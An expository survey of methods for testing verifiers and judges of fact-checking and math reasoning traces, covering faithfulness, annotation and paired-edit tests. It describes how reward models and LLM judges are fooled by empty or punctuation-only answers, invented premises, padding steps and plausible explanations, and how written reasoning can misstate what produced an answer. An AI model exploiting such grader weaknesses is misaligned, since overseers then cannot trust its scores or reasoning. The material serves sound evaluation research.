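A reader with the evidence passages can check whether a trace is sound, but not whether it is faithful, because faithfulness depends on what happened inside the generator. Newark trace A reads the same whether the generator compared the figures or recalled the PolitiFact article. Neither a human expert nor a verifier can tell from the words which one happened, and more training on text wouldn't help either of them.

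Testing faithfulness requires changing the input or the trace and running the generator again. For trace A, a researcher could alter the passages so that local taxes supply 81% of the budget. A generator that compares the figures should now answer True, while one that relies on its memory of the article would probably still answer False. The researcher could instead leave the passages alone, change 10.3% to 81% in the trace, and let the generator continue from there. If it still answers False, the written figure probably didn't determine the verdict. A third test is to add a misleading hint to the prompt and check whether the verdict changes without the trace mentioning the hint. Generators vary from run to run, so each version needs many samples. These tests can expose an unfaithful trace, but passing them doesn't prove that every written step affected the verdict in the way it appears to.

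Work by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues, both from 2023, showed that a written rationale may omit the factors that produced an answer, or justify a decision that was shaped by a biasing feature of the prompt. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 150 studies, dates the concern to this work and still describes a visible trace as "suggestive evidence, not proof of mechanism". It lists the belief that a long trace means good reasoning among the common mistakes in the field.

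Some models do part of their intermediate work in hidden numerical states instead of words. *LatentWeave* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reasoning about images, cites an examination of such models by You Li, Chi Chen and others, which found that the hidden states depended only weakly on the input and the answers depended only weakly on the hidden states. If changing an intermediate step hardly affects the answer, that step is a poor explanation of the answer, whether or not it is written in words.

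Annotators who see only the text can label whether a trace's reasoning is sound, but they should therefore not be asked to label whether it is faithful. Researchers can then compare a verifier's scores with the soundness labels.

### Choosing traces for a reference set

A reference set is a collection of traces whose soundness people have judged separately from the verdict. It needs examples of both sound and unsound reasoning for correct verdicts and for incorrect ones.

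| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | Newark trace A | Newark trace B |
| Wrong verdict | A trace that follows incomplete or misleading passages correctly | Newark trace C |

A trace can reason soundly and still reach the wrong verdict, because fact-checkers often have more evidence than the generator. In the "ObamaCare" example, the fact-checkers' label was Conflicting, but a trace that answered True could be a fair reading of the three printed excerpts.

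A verifier that only detects correct verdicts can appear to detect soundness if the test set has too few traces that reach a correct verdict through unsound reasoning or a wrong verdict through sound reasoning. Discrimination is commonly measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good trace scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a set has 200 traces with correct verdicts, 150 of them sound, and 200 with wrong verdicts, 50 of them sound. A verifier that gives 0.9 to every correct verdict and 0.1 to every wrong one has an AUROC for soundness of 0.75, even though its scores depend only on the verdict. Its AUROC among the traces with correct verdicts is 0.5, which is more informative. The overall AUROC would also be 0.5 if the set had 100 traces for each combination of verdict and soundness.

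The most useful comparison is between a sound and an unsound trace that reach the same correct verdict on the same claim, like A and B. If a verifier's scores depended only on the claim and the verdict label, both traces would get the same score, so any difference must come from the argument. That difference could still reflect length or style, so it helps to match those too.

Researchers know the verdicts before annotation starts, but they don't know which traces are sound. They can first annotate a random sample from each verdict group, then keep drawing traces until the smaller groups are full. They shouldn't use the verifier's scores to find candidates, since this would fill the set with traces that are unusually easy or hard for the verifier.

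The random sample also gives an estimate of how often correct verdicts come with unsound reasoning. If annotators find 30 unsound traces among the first 150 with correct verdicts, the estimate is 20%. Adding more unsound traces to balance the set doesn't change that estimate. A balanced set can show whether a verifier recognises unsound traces, but its proportions don't show how common they are.

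### Labelling the traces

Two people should label every trace independently. They need the claim and the evidence passages, but they shouldn't see the verifier's score, the fact-checkers' verdict or each other's labels. Knowing that a conclusion is correct can make the argument for it look more convincing. They should record separately whether each step follows from the previous ones and whether the passages support each factual statement, because trace B passes the first check but fails the second.

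It also helps to record what kind of mistake makes a trace unsound. The categories Rao and Callison-Burch used for ClaimTrace's errors are a good starting point.

| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Lexical overlap bias | The model takes similar wording as support for the claim |
| Insufficient aggregation | The model fails to combine information from several sentences |
| Negation or temporal confusion | The model misreads a negation or a relationship in time |
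| Overcautiousness | The model rejects a claim because the document doesn't state every part of it explicitly |
| Hallucinated justification | The model gives confident reasoning that the document doesn't support |
| Arithmetic reasoning | The model understands a problem but calculates incorrectly |

The mix of errors varies a lot by subject. On scientific claims, 41.4% of errors came from overcautiousness and 32.8% from confusion over negation or time. On mathematical claims, 43.2% of errors were arithmetic. On general claims, the most common problem was lexical overlap bias, which affected 5.3% of examples. That figure is not comparable with the others because it is a percentage of all examples, including those ClaimTrace got right, rather than of errors.

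These counts cover only wrong verdicts, so they would not include the boiling-water trace, which falsely states that 100C is equivalent to 100F. The categories also have no obvious place for scoping errors like the one in trace B, where a real number is attached to the wrong thing. A reference set for numerical claims should have a separate label for scoping errors.

Chungkham and colleagues carried out a smaller annotation study, with some weaknesses, on QuanTemp to look for "reasoning drift", in which a generator abandons an accurate line of reasoning because it misinterprets the evidence. One of their examples concerns a claim that diaspora remittances exceeded 400 billion Kenyan shillings in 2021. One passage confirmed the figure, and another gave the total as 3,718 million US dollars, which is about the same amount. The generator's trace described some of the figures as not directly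 comparable and gave the verdict Conflicting, whereas the fact-checkers' verdict was True.

Chungkham and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the reasoning showed drift in a stratified sample of 100 claims, and two graduate volunteers checked each judgement. They found that GPT-4o-mini was right 69% of the time and, after correcting its mistakes, that about 34% of the claims showed drift. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 25% to 44%. A judge that always answered "no drift" would have been right about 66% of the time, so GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was only slightly better.

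The volunteers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If both volunteers accepted about 69% of the model's judgements, chance agreement is 0.69² + 0.31² = 0.57, and a kappa of 0.74 means that they agreed on about 89 of the 100 claims. That is good agreement, but both volunteers saw the model's label and explanation before they decided. Two people who read the same explanation may agree more often than two people who work from the trace alone.

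The study also doesn't separate drift from a wrong verdict. The prompt for the judging model includes the correct verdict and lists better "label accuracy" as one sign that a verifier has reduced drift. The model is told to compare reasoning with and without the verifier, which is not quite the same as judging whether a single trace drifts. In every example of drift that Chungkham and colleagues print, the verdict is wrong. The 34% is therefore not an estimate of how many traces are unsound, or of how many correct verdicts have bad reasoning behind them.

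Using a model to judge soundness is much cheaper than paying people, but the results from Wang and colleagues suggest testing the method first. On their 49 hand-labelled critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 36 times when asked directly whether a critique was correct, and 45 times when it could compare the critique with a human one. GPT-4o-mini was right only 13 times when asked directly, worse than random guessing. Newer models will probably do better, but they need the same check against human labels.

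### Measuring a verifier against the labels

For a proportion p measured on n independent items, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 √[p(1 − p)/n].

With 400 items, the margin of error is at most 4.9 percentage points. If a verifier's accept-or-reject decisions match the human labels on 77% of 400 traces, the interval runs from 73% to 81%. But a set of 400 has only 100 traces in each of the four groups, where the margin can be as large as 9.8 points. Suppose that, among traces with correct verdicts, a verifier accepts 80% of the sound ones and 70% of the unsound ones. Treating the two groups as independent, the difference is 10 points with a margin of about 12, so it could easily be due to chance. A verifier whose scores are unrelated to soundness would usually score the sound trace higher in 40 to 60 of 100 matched pairs. Scoring it higher in 75 pairs would be convincing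 evidence that the verifier responds to soundness or to something closely associated with it.

Meng and colleagues published an audit of about this size. Their system uses four checks, each of which prompts a model for a true-or-false judgement of a solution. They compared each check's judgements on 400 items with a separate set of reference judgements.

| Check | Agreement with reference (95% interval) | AUROC for a correct final answer | Correlation between score and length |
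|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent reasoning | 0.77 (0.73–0.81) | 0.73 | +0.21 |
| Correct final answer | 0.91 (0.88–0.94) | 0.89 | +0.07 |
| Complete answer | 0.75 (0.71–0.79) | 0.70 | +0.34 |
| Question understood | 0.80 (0.76–0.84) | 0.75 | +0.16 |

The audit is unusually thorough in giving confidence intervals, reporting calibration error, and testing for two biases. Longer solutions tended to score higher on all four checks, especially the completeness check, and all four were biased towards solutions from models in the same family as the judge.

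The AUROC column is less useful as evidence about reasoning. The first check prompts the model to assess the reasoning rather than the correctness of the final answer, but Meng and colleagues calculated AUROC against the correctness of the final answer. A perfect judge of reasoning would score below 1 if some correct answers had faulty reasoning. Agreement with the reference judgements is more relevant, but Meng and colleagues don't say who made those judgements or how many were positive. If 75% of the answers were complete, a check that approved every answer would also reach the 0.75 in the table. Reporting kappa, or agreement on positive and negative items separately, would rule this out.

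ProcessBench avoids this problem by requiring a verifier to find the first wrong step. A verifier that finds the first error in 40% of faulty solutions and approves 90% of valid ones gets an F1 score of 55, the harmonic mean of the two percentages. The first percentage includes faulty solutions with both correct and incorrect answers, so the result for those with correct answers is worth reporting separately, as the Qwen team did.

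The same scoring would work for fact-checking if annotators checked each trace against the passages and marked the first unsupported or invalid step. In trace B, that step is the opening sentence. A verifier that instead marked the later statement that 86.3% differs from 80% would get no credit, because that statement is true.

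## Checking whether fluent but unsupported justifications score well

Two traces in a reference set may differ in length, wording and structure as well as in soundness, and any of these could explain a difference in score. A paired test controls for most of them. The researcher changes one thing in a trace, scores both versions and records the difference:

Δ = s(edited trace) − s(original trace).

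Rewording a sound trace should leave Δ close to zero. An edit that makes the trace unsound should make Δ clearly negative.

The test needs edits that only reword a trace as well as edits that add invented facts, because a verifier that gave every trace 0.5 would pass on the first kind and one that lowered its score after any change would pass on the second. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured whether seven judging models ignored irrelevant edits and responded to relevant ones when assessing whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators decided which small edits changed the correct verdict. The models kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed it after only 31.9% of those that should have. They responded more often to edits that widened a claim to new cases than to edits that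 removed a hedge or a condition, so a change from "the passages suggest" to "the passages prove" should be tested separately.

These edits would suit trace A from the Newark example, which says that local property taxes supply 10.3% of the school budget, not 80%.

| Edit to trace A | Example | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Of the school budget, 10.3% comes from local property taxes." | Unchanged |
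| Invented premise | Add "State auditors have confirmed this share." | Lower |
| Removed citation | Start from a version that names the district's budget as its source, then delete the source | Somewhat lower |
| Swapped claim | Pair the trace with the claim about "ObamaCare" and jobs | Much lower |

The removed citation is the least clear case. The passages still support the 10.3%, so the trace remains sound, but a reader can no longer see where the figure comes from. A drop in the verifier's score is desirable only if the developer wants justifications that readers can check.

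Trace B wrongly attributes the state's 86.3% to local taxes, so the same test can be run in reverse. Correcting that error in the first sentence should raise the score, but rewording the sentence without correcting it should not.

### Why the verifier needs the evidence

VerifierFC and Prakash's verifier never receive the evidence passages. Suppose a researcher swaps the two percentages in the Newark passages, so that local taxes now supply 86.3% and state aid 10.3%. The passages now support B's first sentence and contradict A's. Each verifier still gets the same input, so s(A) − s(B) doesn't change. If a verifier scored the supported statement higher before the swap, it now scores the unsupported one higher. On a test set that includes every pair with both the original and the swapped passages, it picks the supported statement exactly 50% of the time, regardless of its size or training.

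Real evidence is not balanced in this way, so such a verifier can still beat chance by judging what is plausible. This works worst for surprising facts and recent figures, which are often the ones that need checking. The invented sentence about state auditors is plausible, and nothing in the verifier's input contradicts it, but it is clearly what Rao and Callison-Burch call a hallucinated justification.

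Chungkham and colleagues suggest closing the gap between VerifierFC and a perfect verifier by using better training data or stronger models with "deeper linguistic and numerical understanding". Either could help the verifier find contradictions within a trace but would not supply the missing passages. In CheckThat! 2026, Struß and colleagues provide the evidence along with the claims and traces, so entrants can include it in the input.

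### A paired test on mathematical solutions

Mathematical problems avoid this difficulty because the question contains the facts. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran the paired test on two process reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B. They had GPT-4o edit ProcessBench solutions in eight ways, which produced thousands of pairs. GPT-4o then checked that each harmless edit preserved the mathematics and that each harmful one contained the intended fault. The researchers also inspected pairs in which the edit changed the score by more than 0.5.

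A solution's score was its lowest step score for the Qwen model and its last step score for Skywork. The table gives the average change, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
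| Question swapped for another | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Numbers changed in the question | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Invented assumption added | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Both models did well on the harmless edits, with average score changes of 0.04 or less. They differed on the harmful edits, where an invented assumption lowered a solution's score by an average of 0.78 with the Qwen model and only 0.15 with Skywork.

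The size of the drop varied around the average. Tiwari and colleagues report that after an invented assumption, the Qwen model's score often fell by a full point and often hardly moved. If every change were either 0 or −1, an average of −0.78 would mean that 22% of the solutions kept their score, and the standard deviation would be 0.41. The reported standard deviation is not far from that, at 0.35, so a failure rate of around a fifth seems plausible.

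Skywork's smaller drop has at least two possible explanations other than lower sensitivity to the edits. One is that its scores may have started lower, which would leave them less room to fall. If scores range from 0 to 1 and every edit was made to the same original solutions, the Qwen model's drop of 0.85 after changed numbers means that its original scores averaged at least 0.85, whereas Skywork's need only have averaged 0.45.

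The other explanation is that the two models have different training targets. Skywork is trained to estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, and the Qwen model is trained to find the first wrong step. In Tiwari and colleagues' printed example, the edit adds the assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20, and the calculation continues as before. The assumption is unjustified but may not harm the answer, so a score that predicts success need not fall much. Skywork would still fail as a check on reasoning, but it would be doing what its labels trained it to do. Some of the invented assumptions may also have been too trivial to deserve a large penalty, and the researchers' inspection of large changes would not have found them.

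### Are these models fluency detectors?

Tiwari and colleagues' table doesn't support their conclusion that current process reward models "function as fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". When they changed the numbers in the question and kept the solution word for word the same, its fluency didn't change, but its score fell by 0.85 with one model and 0.45 with the other. The Qwen model also heavily penalised most of the invented assumptions, which were fluent too.

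The small score changes after rewording are also evidence against a simple style bias, although they don't rule one out. GPT-4o wrote all the reworded versions, so they were presumably about as fluent as the originals. A better test would make the prose worse while leaving the mathematics intact, for example by adding spelling mistakes and broken grammar, but none of the eight edits did this. Leaving aside a separate experiment that trained a generator to maximise the scores, the results suggest that each model checks some things and misses others.

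The paper's text also disagrees with its table about which model misses which errors. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork "reliably penalizes" swapped questions, with a peak near −0.8, and that the Qwen model largely fails to do so, but in the table the Qwen model has the larger average drop. Skywork's mean is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of pairs could have lost 0.8 or more, whatever the shape of the distribution (by Cantelli's inequality). Tiwari and colleagues also write in an appendix figure caption that the Qwen model "misses hallucinations", but in the table it penalises them five times as heavily as Skywork does. The two models' results may have been switched somewhere, and only the individual scores could show which version is right. This doesn't affect the finding about rewording, on which the text, captions and table agree.

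### Removing or swapping the question

Removing the question had little effect on the Qwen model in that experiment. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had already found something similar when verifiers selected among solutions. They gave each verifier an incomplete or mismatched input and measured the accuracy of the solutions it chose.

The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. Skywork chose among 16 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The other two verifiers, both based on Llama 3.1 8B, chose among eight solutions by a much weaker generator, Llama 3.2 1B.

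| Input to the verifier | Skywork 7B, process model | Llama 8B, outcome model | Llama 8B, process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier, single solution | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Complete input | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps removed | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half of steps removed | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Question swapped for another | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

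(Two of the Skywork averages are recalculated from the benchmark results, because the printed averages of 64.5 for the missing last half and 64.7 for swapped questions don't match them.)

Without the question, the Llama outcome model still provided 7.4 of its 10.4 points of improvement over a single solution, and the Llama process model provided 6.3 of 8.2. Most of this improvement was therefore available from the solution alone. The Skywork column is weaker evidence because the total improvement was only three points.

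As the last row shows, swapping in the wrong question eliminated the benefit of both Llama verifiers and nearly all of Skywork's, which would not happen if they ignored the question. Xu and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they conclude that the question matters little and that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem. A more likely explanation is that solutions usually restate the facts they use, so a verifier can still check the arithmetic against those facts when the question is missing. If the question is wrong, every solution appears to contradict it.

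The two studies of Skywork's seven-billion-parameter model also show why an average score change isn't enough to predict the effect on selection. Tiwari and colleagues found the same average drop, 0.20, whether the question was removed or swapped. In the selection study, removing the question lowered accuracy by 0.2 points and swapping it lowered accuracy by 2.9. The problem sets differ, but both results can hold because an equal drop for every solution to a problem doesn't change their ranking, while an uneven drop with the same average can change which solution ranks first.

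In fact-checking, coherence is a poor guide to whether statements are supported. Trace B is coherent, so a verifier that mainly compares the parts of a trace with each other would find nothing wrong with it.

### Length and confident wording

A verifier can learn to favour long answers if length predicts the label in its training data. *RRM* (2024), a paper on making reward models more robust, gives the example of a dataset in which the preferred answer is the longer one 80% of the time. A model could match 80% of the preferences just by counting tokens.

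In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five process reward models on 4,687 mathematical solutions. They added confident phrases, inserted steps that only restated or rechecked earlier ones, or reordered steps without breaking their dependencies. The confident phrases had little effect. They raised the score by more than a tenth for 3% to 14% of solutions, depending on the model, and reduced the correlation between score and correctness by at most 0.02.

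Added steps raised the score by more than a tenth for 47.6% of solutions with the Qwen model, but for only 1.9% with a model from the RLHFlow project. Reordering raised it by that much for 32.8% of solutions with the Math-Shepherd verifier. Because the threshold is relative, a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 0.6. Annotators also checked a sample of the reordered solutions and judged the reasoning invalid in 11.3% of them, so some reordered solutions may have deserved a different score.

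The Qwen result looks hard to reconcile with the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, in which extra words changed the same model's score by only −0.01. The method of combining step scores probably explains much of the difference. Tiwari and colleagues lengthened the wording within steps and used the lowest step score. Shihab and colleagues added whole steps, and their analysis assumes that the solution's score is the average over steps. If a solution has k steps with an average score r, and m new steps have an average score q, the average changes by

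m(q − r)/(k + m).

If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their average is 0.75. Adding four true but useless restatements that score 0.95 each would raise the average to 0.85, although the faulty step is still there. The lowest score would remain 0.3 as long as the new steps didn't change the scores of the old ones. The result of a paired test therefore applies to both the verifier and its rule for combining step scores, so a developer who changes the rule needs to repeat the test.

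### Empty answers and plausible explanations

Some judging models accept answers with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten responses containing only punctuation or a stock opening to models that compare a response with a reference answer. On one set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted these responses 66.2% of the time on average, compared with 10.4% for GPT-4o and 0.7% for Claude 4. Zhao and colleagues then trained two new judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 responses cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. The smaller judge accepted almost none of the empty responses and still agreed closely with human graders. Developers who look for this weakness can therefore train it away easily.

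Plausible content is harder to deal with. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judging models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. Of the 180 answers, 96 were wrong. The researchers kept each answer fixed and varied its explanation.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
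| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Ordinary justifications misled the judges as much as persuasive ones. Across 41 persuasion techniques, the strength of the rhetoric did not correlate with the size of the effect. Empty explanations made the judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, and explanations taken from a different question made them much more likely to reject it. Together with the small effect of confident phrases on process reward models, this suggests that the main danger is text that appears to support the answer, rather than a confident tone.

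Overall accuracy barely registers the problem. It fell from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges also accepted more of the correct answers. Cai and colleagues separate the two effects with signal detection theory. Let C be the share of wrong answers rejected, I the share of correct answers rejected, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

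d′ = z(C) − z(I) and c = ½[z(C) + z(I)].

Here d′ measures how well the judge separates correct answers from wrong ones, and c measures how reluctant it is to accept any answer. Calculated from the average rates in the table, d′ changes from 0.54 to 0.61 and c from −0.46 to −0.84 when a plain justification is added. The judges became more lenient without becoming clearly better or worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

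This leniency matters a great deal when a system accepts every trace above a fixed score, but less in best-of-N, where every trace comes with a justification and only the order counts. The effect varied widely between judges, averaging about 20 points for the open models, while two of the six proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when given an explanation. All 14 judges had the image, so access to the evidence doesn't guarantee that a judge will rely on it.

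### Checking support sentence by sentence

In fact-checking, a judge can compare each sentence of a trace with the passage that should support it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers that quote medical guidelines, sets strict rules for this comparison. The judge may use the question to understand what a sentence is about, but only the quotation counts as evidence. If the quotation contradicts any point in a sentence, the judge marks the whole sentence as contradicted. If two verdicts fit equally well, the judge chooses the one that gives less credit.

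Under these rules, the first sentence of trace B counts as contradicted, and the added sentence about state auditors counts as unsupported. Sentences that only draw a conclusion need to be checked for validity instead.

Such judges are much better at detecting citations to the wrong document than citations to the wrong part of the right document. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real citations in court opinions and legal briefs, then gave 14 model configurations the cited text. They caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They often missed these errors because they treated a shared topic as support. Trace B contains the same kind of error, since its figure comes from the wrong line of the right budget.

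False alarms are just as important. In court opinions, GPT-4o caught 60.6% of the wrong pages but also rejected 34.9% of valid citations. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught almost as many wrong pages (59.8%) but rejected only 13.1% of valid citations. Some of the altered citations may have been acceptable, because legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time on a small sample.

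*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) describes a test with unusually good controls. Each faulty answer cited an internet standard that a newer document had replaced. The matched correct answers cited the replacement, the old standard at a date when it was still current, or a different standard that a newer document had updated but not replaced. A judge that objected to any old document would fail on these controls. A fault counted as caught only if the judge gave the right reason.

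For 24 of the test's 48 faults, the researchers removed the replacement standard from a register, which then listed the old standard as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of these 24 faults when the prompt contained both documents and no register, but only one when it also contained the register's line. The other three judges also caught fewer with the line included. A trace that cites an official-sounding source could plausibly have a similar effect on a verifier, so adding invented authorities is a good choice of edit.

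When a verifier returns only a number, researchers have to rely more on a control to work out why a score changed, since adding any sentence to a trace may change its score. To isolate the effect of an invented sentence, they can compare it with a supported one of similar length in the same place. In trace A, "State aid supplies 86.3% of the budget" could serve as the control for the invented sentence "State auditors have confirmed this share."

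Running a large model on every sentence takes a lot of compute, particularly in training. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a substitute called CorVer that needs less. A small model extracts the subject and object of a sentence, and an index of Wikipedia returns how often their words occur near each other. The sentence gets a reward of −0.2 if they never do, −0.1 for one to four occurrences, 0 for five to 19 and +0.1 for 20 or more. When Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand, 24% of those with no co-occurrences were correct, compared with 81% of those with at least 20.

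CorVer's reward is a real signal, but it measures association rather than support. CorVer discards the relation between subject and object, so "she was born in Paris" and "she died in Paris" get the same reward. Newark traces A and B would also get the same reward if the extractor picked out "local property taxes" and "school budget" from both. About a fifth of the sentences in the highest group were false, and CorVer penalizes rare truths.

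Training with CorVer also shows that answer accuracy can improve without a similar improvement in reasoning. It raised the average accuracy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on five question-answering benchmarks from 30.3% to 37.7%. In a separate test of the model's written reasoning, the share of factual statements that were supported rose only from 83.7% to 85.0%.

### Which score changes count as failures

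The score changes after rewording give a baseline for each verifier. Skywork's scores changed by −0.02 on average when solutions were rephrased, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so about 95% of the changes would lie between −0.12 and +0.08 if they were roughly normally distributed. Skywork fails when an invented premise lowers its score by less than 0.12, because rewording alone could have that much effect. If the changes after adding an invented premise are also roughly normal, Skywork would fail on about 46% of those solutions. A researcher with the individual scores can count the failures directly, without assuming a normal distribution.

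A clear drop in score can still be too small to change which traces a system selects or accepts. Suppose adding an invented premise lowers a trace's score from 0.95 to 0.80, but the next-best trace for the claim scores 0.60. Best-of-N will still return the trace with the invented premise. Evaluators can catch this by recording whether the edited trace would still be selected, or would still pass the threshold if the system uses one.

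The verifier also fails if harmless rewording changes its score a lot, up or down. If the score barely changes when the claim or question is removed, that is not necessarily a failure, because the trace may restate everything needed to check it. Swapping in an unrelated claim is a fairer test, since a justification for one claim should not score well as a justification for an unrelated one.

### How many pairs the test needs

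The number of pairs depends on the size of the change to detect, δ, and on the standard deviation of the changes, σ. For an 80% chance of detecting an average change at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate requirement is

n = 7.85 (σ/δ)².

Skywork's figures for invented assumptions are σ = 0.30 and δ = 0.15, so 32 pairs are enough to detect an average drop of that size. Detecting a drop of 0.05 with the same σ takes 283 pairs.

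Estimating how often a verifier fails takes more pairs than showing that its average score falls. If 30 of 100 invented premises fail to lower the score, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 21% to 39%. With 120 failures in 400 pairs, it runs from 25.5% to 34.5%. Even if a verifier passes on all 24 pairs in a small test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 12%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 pairs without a failure.

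These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same claim are not. With m pairs per claim and a correlation ρ between their results, the effective number of pairs is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Five edits to each of 60 claims make 300 pairs, but if ρ is 0.5, they carry as much information as 100 independent pairs. Using 300 different claims with one invented premise each would test invented premises much better.

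## Checking whether wrong numbers lower the score

A trace can contain two kinds of numerical error. An arithmetic error is a mistake in calculating or comparing the right figures. A scoping error applies a figure to the wrong thing, which can leave both the arithmetic and the verdict correct. For example, Newark trace B attributes the state's 86.3% to local property taxes.

A reader can find most arithmetic errors with a calculator, usually without looking beyond the trace. Finding a scoping error usually requires going back to the evidence.

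*Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning* (Smink, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, sorts scoping errors by where the number came from.

| Type | Source of the number | Example from a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | The claim or the evidence | A claim that 50% of households would get lower water bills turns into one about "a 50% decrease in bills" |
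| Extrapolative | A calculation from other numbers | The generator adds police killings for all of 2020 to an estimate for all of 2021, then compares the total with a claim about April 2020 to April 2021 |
| Parametric | The generator's memory | The generator puts the Muslim share of Brussels at 2.5%, a figure found nowhere in the evidence |

Trace B's error is extractive. One sentence can also contain both a scoping error and an arithmetic error. One claim put Lagos State's revenue in 1999 at 700 million naira a month. The generator compared this with the early 2021 average of 44.5 billion naira a month and called the 2021 figure "significantly lower". Using the 2021 figure is a scoping error, and calling it lower is an arithmetic error.

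### How often scoping errors occur

Smink had a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek check claims from QuanTemp and answer questions from FinQA, a set of 8,281 questions that require calculations from companies' financial reports. An annotator then looked for errors in 79 of the model's reasoning traces.

| | QuanTemp (38 traces) | FinQA (41 traces) |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with a scoping error | 17 (44.7%) | 11 (26.8%) |
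| Scoping errors among traces with a correct answer | 8 of 19 (42.1%) | 1 of 26 (3.8%) |
| Scoping errors among traces with a wrong answer | 9 of 19 (47.4%) | 10 of 15 (66.7%) |
| Scoping errors that contributed to a wrong answer | 6 of 17 (35.3%) | 9 of 11 (81.8%) |
| Traces with an arithmetic error | 2 (5.3%) | 10 (24.4%) |

In FinQA, where the answer is usually a number, a figure from the wrong row or year nearly always makes the answer wrong. In fact-checking, however, scoping errors were almost as common in traces with correct verdicts as in traces with wrong ones. Traces like B are therefore common in this sample, and about four in ten traces with correct verdicts contained a misused number.

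The sample is small, so the 95% confidence intervals for the share of traces with a scoping error are wide, from about 29% to 61% for QuanTemp and from 13% to 40% for FinQA. The labels are also uncertain. Smink recruited four more annotators, but only one finished, and that person and the main annotator had low agreement on the half they both labelled (a kappa of 0.31). They settled their disagreements afterwards. Changing a few labels would not remove the contrast between the two datasets, but it would change the exact percentages.

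### Judging one quantity at a time

To measure scoping errors on thousands of traces, Smink first tried a single prompt. A judging model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, received the claim, evidence, trace and correct answer, and reported any errors it found. On QuanTemp, it reported scoping errors in 42.0% of traces with a wrong verdict but only 4.8% of those with a correct one. The annotator found them in 42.1% of traces with a correct verdict. Giving the judge the correct answer probably caused much of this difference, and it made the labels nearly useless for telling trace A from trace B.

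The second method withholds the correct answer and works through the trace number by number:

1. A language parser finds the quantities in the claim, the evidence and the trace, and merges repeated mentions.
2. If a quantity in the trace matches one in the claim or evidence, the pipeline treats it as extractive. Otherwise the judging model decides whether the generator calculated it or recalled it.
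3. The judging model checks each quantity. For an extractive one, it has to quote the source sentence and compare the unit, scale, subject and period. For a calculated one, it checks the calculation and whether the inputs belong together. For a recalled one, it accepts common knowledge but rejects specific facts that have no support.
4. The judging model weights each quantity by its influence on the answer, with the weights adding up to 1.
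5. The pipeline flags the trace if any misused quantity has a weight of at least 1/(2n), where n is the number of quantities in the trace.

Trace B has two quantities, 86.3% and 80%, so the threshold is 0.25. The source sentence for 86.3% is about state aid, which is the wrong subject. The verdict depends on comparing the two numbers, so 86.3% should get a weight of around 0.5, and the pipeline should flag the trace.

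The pipeline agreed only modestly with the human labels. Smink reports weighted F1 scores of 57.9 for QuanTemp and 64.7 for FinQA. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for "error" and "no error" in proportion to how common each label is. A judge that always answered "no error" would have scored about 49 on QuanTemp and 62 on FinQA, so the pipeline was barely better than no check at all on FinQA, in this sample of 41 traces.

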